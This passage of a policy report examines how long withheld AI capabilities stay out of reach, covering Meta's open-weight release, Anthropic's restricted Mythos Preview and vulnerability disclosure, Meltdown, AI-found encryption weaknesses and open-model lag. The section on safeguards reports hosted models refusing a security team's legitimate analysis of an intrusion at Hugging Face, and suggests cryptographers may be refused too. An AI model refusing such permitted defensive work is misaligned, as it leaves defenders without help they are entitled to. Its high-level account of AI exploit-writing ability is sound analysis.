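Those conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is legally unclear whether people may freely use the outputs to train other models. That is in tension with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation, in which Chan quotes the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe".

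European law may give Meta a further reason to open some models. Kitson notes that the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. The exemption could be a reason to release Glimmer, which is small and has an Apache licence. It is a less convincing reason to release Spark Open, because its licence is restrictive and its size makes a systemic-risk finding more likely.

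Published thresholds would help outsiders judge Meta's motives. If a lab states in advance which test results will keep a model closed, it cannot easily change the threshold when a model turns out to be valuable. Outsiders would also need to see the test results. Zuckerberg said in August that an independent board would approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios. Meta did not mention the board when it announced Spark Open two months later. A public board review of both Spark Open and Wonder would be much better evidence than the statement that a model met its thresholds.

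Another useful sign of a lab's motives is how it responds when a rival publishes a model with the same dangerous abilities. Opening its own model then adds less risk, so the lab loses its main safety reason for keeping it closed, though the model may still earn money. A decision to open the model is harder to interpret, because the rival's release also makes a closed model less valuable, and the lab may open it only because it has stopped selling.

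Spark 1.3 could provide such a test. It has the same base model as Spark Open, which Meta judged safe to publish, but Meta had not published Spark 1.3's weights by mid-October. Later training may have given Spark 1.3 dangerous skills that Spark Open lacks. If Meta's evaluations show no such difference, the most likely reason for keeping it closed is commercial. Wonder can't provide the same test because it is both valuable and potentially dangerous.

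OpenAI's motives with gpt-oss were just as mixed. It released a model weaker than the o3 model it was selling. But it also published a method that others could criticise, and admitted that gpt-oss might slightly raise biological ability. Outsiders can assess that reasoning without deciding whether OpenAI was sincere.

### What the wait until October prevented

Spark Open was the strongest American open-weight model when it came out, but several Chinese ones were as good or better. Lambert placed it above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 on 18 August. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western ones until Meta and Reflection, an American start-up, released models in the same week.

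Meta withheld Spark's weights for a little over six months. For roughly the second half of that time, an attacker who wanted a strong general model did not need to wait for Meta, because anyone could download K3, which was more capable overall than the version Meta eventually released.

However, a model's general ability can differ from its ability to help make a weapon. K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested, though Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 suggests that this was not true of every Chinese open model. For biology, the most direct evidence is Meta's April test, in which an open model already scored slightly higher than Spark. For chemistry, Spark led all three open models by at least 13 points, so withholding it in the spring may have kept some useful ability from people who would misuse it. Meta did not repeat the comparison in its October announcement, so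 it is unclear how long that lead lasted.

The delay also gave Meta time for the extra safety training. The training helps if people choose Spark Open over models with weaker safeguards, as many ordinary users probably will. It does little to stop someone determined to misuse a model, who can pick whichever open model refuses least.

The wait probably mattered most to organisations that wanted an American model. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones with similar performance for their size. Until October, a bank or hospital that would not run a Chinese model had to use a weaker open model or send its data to a hosted service.

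## Security flaws found by private AI models: fixes shared, methods withheld

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not offer it to the public. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to repair their own software, and it reported flaws to open projects itself. It kept the model and the list of unrepaired flaws private.

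Withholding such a list for a few months can be enough, provided that people write the fixes and install them in that time.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells its maintainers first. The maintainers confirm the flaw, prepare a fix in private and release it, and the finder publishes the details later. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure, and the period of silence an embargo. Wittmann and colleagues borrowed the practice when they warned DNA-synthesis companies about AI-designed toxins.

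The finder normally sets a deadline, because otherwise the owner may leave the flaw unrepaired for years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, which the company follows. The finder publishes 90 days after discovering the flaw or, if a fix comes sooner, about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it.

Open projects find it harder than companies do to keep security flaws under embargo. A company can ship a fix as compiled code, which an attacker has to reverse-engineer, but an open project's fix is source code that anyone can read, sometimes weeks before most users have installed it. The maintainers can describe the change as routine cleanup, but a careful reader may still work out what it fixes.

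### The Linux patches for Meltdown

Meltdown was a flaw in most Intel processors of the previous two decades. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether it will need the results. The affected chips briefly let an ordinary program use data from the kernel, the protected core of the operating system, before checking whether the program had permission. The chip then threw the result away, but traces remained in a small, fast memory called the cache. The program could work out the protected data, which might include passwords, by timing its own memory accesses.

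Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported the flaw to Intel in June 2017, and two other teams found it independently. The companies involved agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Meanwhile, Linux developers, who work in public, had to change how the kernel manages memory.

The Linux developers could explain their fix truthfully without mentioning Meltdown. They adapted a method of hiding the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, which researchers in Graz, Austria, had already published as a defence against a less serious problem. But the change was large and made some programs noticeably slower, and kernel developers normally resist such changes. This time they accepted it within about two months and began adding it to older versions over the Christmas holidays, so observers concluded that it must be fixing something serious.

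On 26 December an engineer at AMD, Intel's main competitor, asked the developers to leave the change switched off on AMD's chips because those chips do not let a program reach protected data, even when they are working ahead. This explanation nearly described the flaw in Intel's chips. On 2 January *The Register*, a technology news site, reported a serious design flaw in Intel processors, and the next day a researcher posted evidence of having reproduced the attack. Google and the other finders published that day, six days earlier than planned.

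The embargo had lasted seven months, so most large companies had fixes ready or nearly ready. Smaller projects had less warning. FreeBSD's developers, who work on another open operating system, heard about the flaw only in late December, and OpenBSD's developers learned of it from the news.

In 2018, only a few experts could turn the patches into a working attack within days. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now build a working attack from public clues about a flaw. If he is right, a fix that is in public code for a month before users install it may help attackers more than it used to. Madhavapeddy wants open projects to write and release fixes faster.

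### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, mostly organisations whose software many others rely on. The partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could use.

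Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, outside security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75 of them.

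One of the fixed flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an attack that let someone forge the certificates a browser uses to check a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: most of the 90-day deadlines had not passed, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason weakened over the following months.

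| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found in open projects | Marked fixed | Withdrawn | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 23,019 | 97 | | |
| Early September | 26,153 | 202 | 245 | 2 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 419 | 1,654 |

The May count of fixes covers flaws of every severity and comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The later rows come from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws and has followed Anthropic's public record since it appeared. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the September figures, and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) gives the November figures. In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws and 15 fixes to its count.

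The 217 fixes are only part of the project's results, though trade journalists treated them as the whole, as in Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German analysis that checked VulnCheck's count against Anthropic's own, points out that the record leaves out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make in their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 217. VulnCheck also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. Flaws usually enter the catalogue at about the time they are fixed, so the record probably misses some fixes in open projects too.

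Even so, Anthropic was finding flaws in volunteers' software far faster than the volunteers were fixing them. The rising number of duplicate reports may also be a bad sign. Some could be the model's own repeats, but if someone else had already reported a flaw, Anthropic was not the only one who knew about it.

### How maintainers coped

Many maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports when Anthropic's reports arrived. Several told the company they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to report more slowly. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Other maintainers preferred to see everything at once, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked reports.

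Unchecked reports move work from the finder to the maintainer. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings it has checked are real. Both figures may be right, because a real bug may pose no security risk, but the maintainer still has to read the report.

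Some projects took a break from security reports. The curl project did so in the summer, and the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after many widely used JavaScript projects, did so from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, recalls that the foundation watched for emergencies and none came. It published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total, even though the break covered almost half the month. Gascón adds that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software.

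Checking reports before sending them helps maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that staff in a GitHub and Microsoft pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects. As their title suggests, a proposed fix helps a maintainer more than another bug report.

Companies have fixed flaws in their own code much faster than open projects have. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to fix over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies being able to repair their code directly, whereas open projects usually depend on volunteers and an embargo. A shortage of people to write and check fixes therefore probably slowed open projects more than a lack of access to a stronger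 model did.

### How large the gain was

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It assessed the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to exploit them by writing programs that use them to break in. Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

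Other tests fit the first conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Mozilla's tenfold increase also suggests a real gain in finding flaws, but the number a team finds depends partly on how long it looks and how much computing power it uses.

Whether a model is better at finding flaws or at exploiting them matters for deciding whether to withhold it. Anthropic says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. If Mythos Preview was mainly better at exploitation, Anthropic was withholding the capability attackers wanted most, while defenders could do much of their searching with public models. But defenders also have a use for exploits, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real, which helps an overworked maintainer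 decide what to fix first.

Epoch's estimate also gives a rough idea of how long the advantage could last. On the earlier trend, the best models would have reached the same level in about November 2026.

### From restricted preview to public release

On 9 June, nine weeks after launching Glasswing, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The US export order then took Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 offline for much of June.

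The nine weeks were short compared with the time repairs took. In Commey's model, early access gives defenders a head start only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. By late May, maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open projects, so many were probably still unrepaired when Fable 5 came out. Projects with unrepaired flaws depended on the safeguards to keep Fable 5's users from exploiting them.

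Anthropic has kept the split between public and restricted versions. Its current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic now withholds permission for the public to use certain abilities on servers it controls.

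OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement. In early September it said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, and that only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The previous week, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to strengthen their cyber defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

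None of this restricts open-weight models. Kimi K3 lagged at hacking, so the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview may have been Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released on 18 August, 19 weeks after Glasswing began. The evidence is Anthropic's September warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos. A competitor's warning is weaker evidence than a published direct comparison, and Anthropic has several models called Mythos, so it may not have meant Mythos Preview. If the warning is right, anyone with enough computing power has had a substitute since August, when maintainers were still working through the spring's reports.

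### The encryption findings of December 2026

Anthropic has treated its discoveries about encryption differently depending on whether people use the affected method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a standard encryption method. Anthropic published both attacks because neither affected a system in use.

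On 30 November it also published results on lattices, the mathematics behind the US government's newest encryption standards. These post-quantum standards are designed to resist quantum computers, which could break today's common encryption methods if anyone built one large enough. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, says that the new attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe.

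Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had privately told the government about more serious discoveries, which affected encryption already in use. The agency told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models.

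The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards.

The British government learned of the discovery from the US through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The most likely attackers are therefore foreign intelligence services, which are also the best placed to find the weaknesses themselves.

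### What the NSA's advice gave away

The advice revealed part of the secret within hours, much as the Linux patches had. The NSA told network operators to look for certain types of encryption, including all but two kinds of elliptic curve. Many websites and messaging apps use these mathematical structures to agree on secret keys, and the most common ones work with 256-bit numbers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, published the same day, Valsorda (2026) noticed that both exceptions were larger curves. The NSA also still accepted RSA, an older method, as a temporary measure.

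Valsorda, who maintains encryption software, inferred that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The NSA had not mentioned progress on quantum computers, so the attack probably ran on ordinary computers. Bellovin interpreted the advice similarly. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed these inferences.

The NSA could hardly have avoided giving this hint, because an operator can't replace a weak method without knowing which one it is. The hint also reveals much less than the attack itself would. An expert who knew where to look could reproduce Meltdown within days because the trick was short, but a new mathematical attack might take years to reconstruct. Still, a lab with a strong model now has a good reason to use it to search for attacks on 256-bit curves.

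The lack of detail also caused problems. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes online rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and break important systems. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

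### How long such a secret can last

Two labs found the weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that the secret will not last long. As the companies say, the weaknesses had always existed, and mathematicians have studied elliptic curves for decades without reporting them. The labs probably found them so close together because their models had become good enough, and other labs' models are improving too. Similarly, three teams independently found Meltdown after it had existed for about two decades, because earlier research had made that kind of flaw easier to see.

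The companies have not said whether they found the same weakness, and either answer would be bad for a plan that depends on secrecy. If they found the same one, a third lab with a similar model could probably find it too. If they found different ones, each secret might last longer, but there would probably be more such weaknesses for others to discover.

Outsiders can't calculate the interval because the companies withheld the dates. The two discoveries may also be less independent than they appear, if one lab heard a rumour that the other had succeeded. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, as in the estimates Casper and colleagues cite, a downloadable equivalent of these unreleased models might take a year or more. A well-funded foreign lab could match them sooner, particularly after the NSA's hint, unless the work also needed rare expertise or enormous computing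 power. An intelligence agency may have known all along. Soghoian asks whether the NSA did, but only people with access to classified information can answer that.

Defenders will need longer than that. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 for their highest-priority systems. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse, and many people will get it through automatic updates, but some old equipment is hard to update. Replacing the encryption also does not protect messages that a foreign agency has already recorded and can decrypt later. Keeping the method secret only delays their decryption, though many of the messages may no longer matter by then.

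The US government has tried to control the research as well as the results. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already stopped the labs' AI research on cryptography. The agency had also proposed that researchers hold security clearances and that it see new findings first. In their statement the day before, the labs had argued against slowing this work, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". They have a commercial interest in that argument, but their own experience supports it. If two labs could find such weaknesses separately, stopping both would not prevent another lab from doing so.

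Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used encryption. Cryptographers test encryption by attacking it, so the models may refuse to help some of them with legitimate work.

### When safeguards refuse a defender

In July 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Its security team tried to use hosted AI models to analyse the records of the attack and work out what the intruders had done, but the models refused. The team finished the analysis with an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own computers.

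Records of an attack can contain the attacker's commands and code, so a request to explain them can look like a request for help with an attack. A hosted model may refuse because it can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers. Developers can make it refuse less often, but then it will also help more attackers.

Verifying users solves part of the problem. Since the spring, Anthropic has let approved security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards against hacking. This works for a company that applied before it needed help, but a victim that applies during a break-in loses time it may not have. A volunteer who maintains a small project may never have heard of the programme.

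A team that runs an open model itself can set it up not to refuse and can keep sensitive records in-house. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to run one at short notice. A small hospital in the same position probably would have lacked these resources, so it would have had to analyse the records by hand or pay a specialist.

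## How long the withheld part stayed out of reach

In nine of the sixteen cases below, the public had some substitute for the withheld part within about six months. This period runs from when the developer announced the work or shared the rest of it (for the flu papers, from the request to cut them) until anyone could get something good enough for the same main purpose. "In part" means the substitute covered only some of what the developer had withheld.

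| Case | Shared | Kept | How it got out | Time to a public substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, 1998 | Browser code | Encryption code | Australian programmers put it back | One night |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Pictures, for subscribers | Weights and code | Theft | A few days |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, for approved researchers | Weights, from everyone else | Leak | One week |
| DeepSeek's engine, 2025 | Libraries and model design | The full engine | vLLM's developers wrote their own code | Weeks, in part |
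| Muse Spark, 2026 | Use of the model | Weights | Moonshot published Kimi K3 | 3 to 4 months |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Paper and limited website | Code and weights | A start-up rebuilt it | 4 months |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Flaw reports | The model | Z.ai published GLM-5.3 | 4 to 5 months |
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | News of the result | Methods | The authors published in full | 4 to 6 months |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Outline and smaller models | The full model | Two students rebuilt it | 6 months |
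| Evo 2, 2025 | Weights, code and most data | Knowledge of human viruses | Outsiders trained it further | 8 months, in part |
| Embedded Linux, early 2000s | Generic code | Code for new products | Firms released it with the device | About a year |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Medical findings | Gene sequence | The authors released it | About a year |
| Kerberos 4, 1989 | Login system | Encryption code | An Australian programmer rewrote it | Under 20 months |
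| ESM3, 2024 | Small version | Large versions | The same team published newer models elsewhere | 23 months, in part |
| DNA-screening study, 2025 | Paper | Dangerous sequences and some code | No known substitute | Over 14 months so far |
| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | A warning | The weaknesses and methods | No known substitute | Unknown |

The holders of the flu papers, the botulinum sequence and embedded Linux made the withheld part available themselves, so those three times mostly reflect the holders' own plans. Without these cases and the two with no known substitute, the median is four months. The sample probably favours short times, because people write about a withheld part when others want it, and the table cannot include secrets that outsiders never learned about.

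### Why the times differ

NovelAI's and Meta's model files leaked within days because of how they were guarded, not because the models were easy to build. For the parts that others had to rebuild, cost only partly explains the delay. The largest ESM3 model was expensive to train and is still private. But AlphaFold 3 probably cost more to rebuild than GPT-2, and its substitute came sooner. Drug companies could make money from AlphaFold 3, and at least four teams rebuilt it. Several groups had copied GPT-2 by August 2019, but they had little to gain from publishing a full-size model.

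How long the withheld part stays out of reach also depends on what is already public. Mozilla regained its encryption after a night, while Kerberos took almost 20 months, largely because a free version of Mozilla's missing code already existed.

Proof that something is possible should also speed up rivals. The table can't show by how much, because nearly all these developers had announced what they had, and there are no unannounced cases for comparison.

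The shared part can reveal a lot about the withheld part, or very little. DeepMind's paper explained AlphaFold 3's method in detail. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training code, and Connor Leahy's first copy of the model failed partly because he had to guess the settings. Security fixes may now reveal the most. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned the published fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per release.

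Real attacks don't yet seem to have sped up in the same way. In *SoK*, a review of a decade of public records on software flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) looked at flaws that attackers began using soon after disclosure. For these flaws, the median time from public record to listing as exploited was two to five days every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Either attackers are not using these models much, or the records miss the attacks that use them.

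### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

When a lab withholds a model, the most likely public substitute is another lab's open-weight release. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up, on 3 December 2026, when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each of the best open-weight models on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

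Such a figure grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. An average over many days is steadier, and Epoch AI calculated one for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model must score higher rather than come within the margin of error. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

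Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, using a different kind of data. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. If the closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the open one can handle tasks of about seven hours.

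Epoch gives two reasons why its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their best models.

For misuse, a gap in a particular skill, such as hacking, matters more than a general one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and with simulated networks that the model must break into step by step. The best-known simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks.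 Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It also treats the network result as the weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than short tasks and a model that gets stuck may lack long-range planning rather than hacking skill. Unlike a well-protected company, the networks have no active defenders. A full-length attempt on a network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the Claude models it matched.

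The gap has since stayed about the same, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a lag of about five months. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the weights. If so, removing it did not keep the model below the level that closed models had reached in June.

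Other estimates of the lag in hacking range from about four to eight months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking tests. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, placed the same model about four months behind. Lbath and colleagues fitted trend lines to twelve security tests since 2024 and found a lag of about eight months, perhaps partly because the earlier years raise the average.

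Models also reach a given test score before anyone puts them to work. Lbath and colleagues looked for the first documented systems that found real flaws without human help. If most of the reported flaws had to be genuine, open-weight models did this about 10 months after the first system of any kind. The lag rose to about 14 months if the reports had to be as reliable as an expert's. Both figures are upper limits, since someone may have used an open model this way earlier without reporting it.

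### Time spent in private

Most of these measures count from the date a closed model became public, but the lab had the model before then. Raschka notes that private models may have reached the same scores earlier.

For Mythos Preview, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. The open substitute GLM-5.3 arrived 10 or 11 weeks after the June release of Fable 5, Mythos Preview's public counterpart, but 19 or 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic must have had the model for some time before the announcement.

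GLM-5.3 was a close substitute for Mythos Preview in writing attacks. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. These results are better evidence than Anthropic's general warning in September.

Open-weight labs also keep models private before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. The release date is usually given as 18 August, but the public may not have got the weights until nearer the end of the month. Two weeks makes little difference to the total, but a lab that kept such a model private for six months would look six months less advanced than it was.

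For a lab deciding whether to withhold something, the useful measure is the time between the day it first had the ability and the day someone else published a substitute. Outsiders rarely know the first date, so published lags probably underestimate how long a lab's private lead lasts.

### Several labs looking for the same method

A secret lasts less time when more people are looking for it, and the effect can be large. Suppose four labs are working independently to find a method that a fifth has kept secret. Each would need two years on average, and its chance of success in any month is the same however long it has been trying. Each lab's discovery rate is then 0.5 a year. These rates add up, as they do for the different routes to a substitute in Commey's model, so the four labs have a combined rate of two a year, and the average wait for the first discovery is half a year. The chance that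 at least one lab has succeeded is 63% by then and 86% by the end of the first year.

The wait is so short because one of the four labs is likely to be lucky. If every lab needed exactly two years, the first would also take two years. Real labs fall between these two cases because they read the same papers, hire each other's staff and buy the same chips, so they tend to succeed or get stuck together. The monthly chance of success also changes, because a method that is out of reach for one generation of models may be fairly easy for the next, as may have happened with the encryption weaknesses.

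### One lab is enough to publish

A rival that finds the method may also keep it secret. Suppose five labs now have it, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it in any given year, independently of the others. Although each lab is very unlikely to publish in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41% in the first year (1 − 0.9^5), 65% over two years, and 93% over five.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each act alone in a way that affects everyone. Each judges imperfectly whether the action would do good, and the most optimistic one acts. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits, even if nobody is reckless.

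In the example, the 10% could be the chance that a lab wrongly decides a harmful method is safe to publish. If the five labs agreed to publish only when at least three of them thought it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall from 41% to under 1%. Similarly, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in such a position give weight to what the others think instead of acting on their own judgement alone.

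This works less well when the labs rely on the same faulty evidence, because they tend to make the same mistake. A cautious majority can also keep a useful defence from the public, and in that case it is better if a single lab can publish anyway. But without an agreement, one person's restraint can achieve little. Leahy decided not to publish a full-size copy of GPT-2, and about two months later the two students at Brown published theirs.

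### How often people rediscover software flaws

Software flaws provide the best data on rediscovery because finders file dated reports. In 2017 RAND, an American research institute, estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year, a figure that Lbath and colleagues still cite. At that rate, half of a collection of such flaws would still be secret after almost 12 years. If a finder reported a flaw but kept it from the public for the usual 90 days, the risk that someone else found it in that time would be about 1.4%.

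In a study published the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found that flaws were rediscovered more often. They used flaws reported in popular software such as browsers, where many researchers look for the same bugs. A private collection is more likely to contain flaws that are hard to find, so both studies may be right about their own samples.

Both studies cover a period when people did most of the searching, with simpler tools than today's models. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three public models could find six bugs linked to Mythos, with three attempts at each bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, at a total cost of about $61. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once and Kimi K2 never did. GPT-5.5's successes were all on the same three bugs, and repeated runs didn't help with the other three, where all nine attempts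 failed.

However, different models miss different flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models on flaws that other AI systems had already found in real programs. The models rediscovered most of them, though no single run did. Repeated runs with one model found more, and dividing the same number of runs among several models found still more. The test gave the models the files that contained the flaws, which made the task much easier than searching a whole program.

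These are success rates per attempt, so they can't be compared with RAND's yearly figure, and there doesn't seem to be a new yearly figure for AI-assisted searching. But many more people are now finding flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders in the public catalogue from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never had one before. Where the age of the code is known, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October as in 2025, so a flaw that has stayed hidden for a decade is now less likely to stay hidden for another year. Most records don't list the tool used, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

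Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public, because they assume others can find it too. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo on disclosing it ended.

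## Who is delayed: skilled attackers, casual misusers and defenders

Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by roughly four to eight months, but the wait for a substitute may differ between users. A spy agency may get one sooner, while a volunteer who maintains a small program may wait much longer.

### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing AI research that people could misuse leads to more misuse or less. It leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of labs, so its answer settles only part of a lab's decision about whether to publish.

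A publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. It therefore makes the most difference to people skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A new idea on its own mainly helps strong teams that had not thought of it. Finished code helps weaker teams, and weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model.

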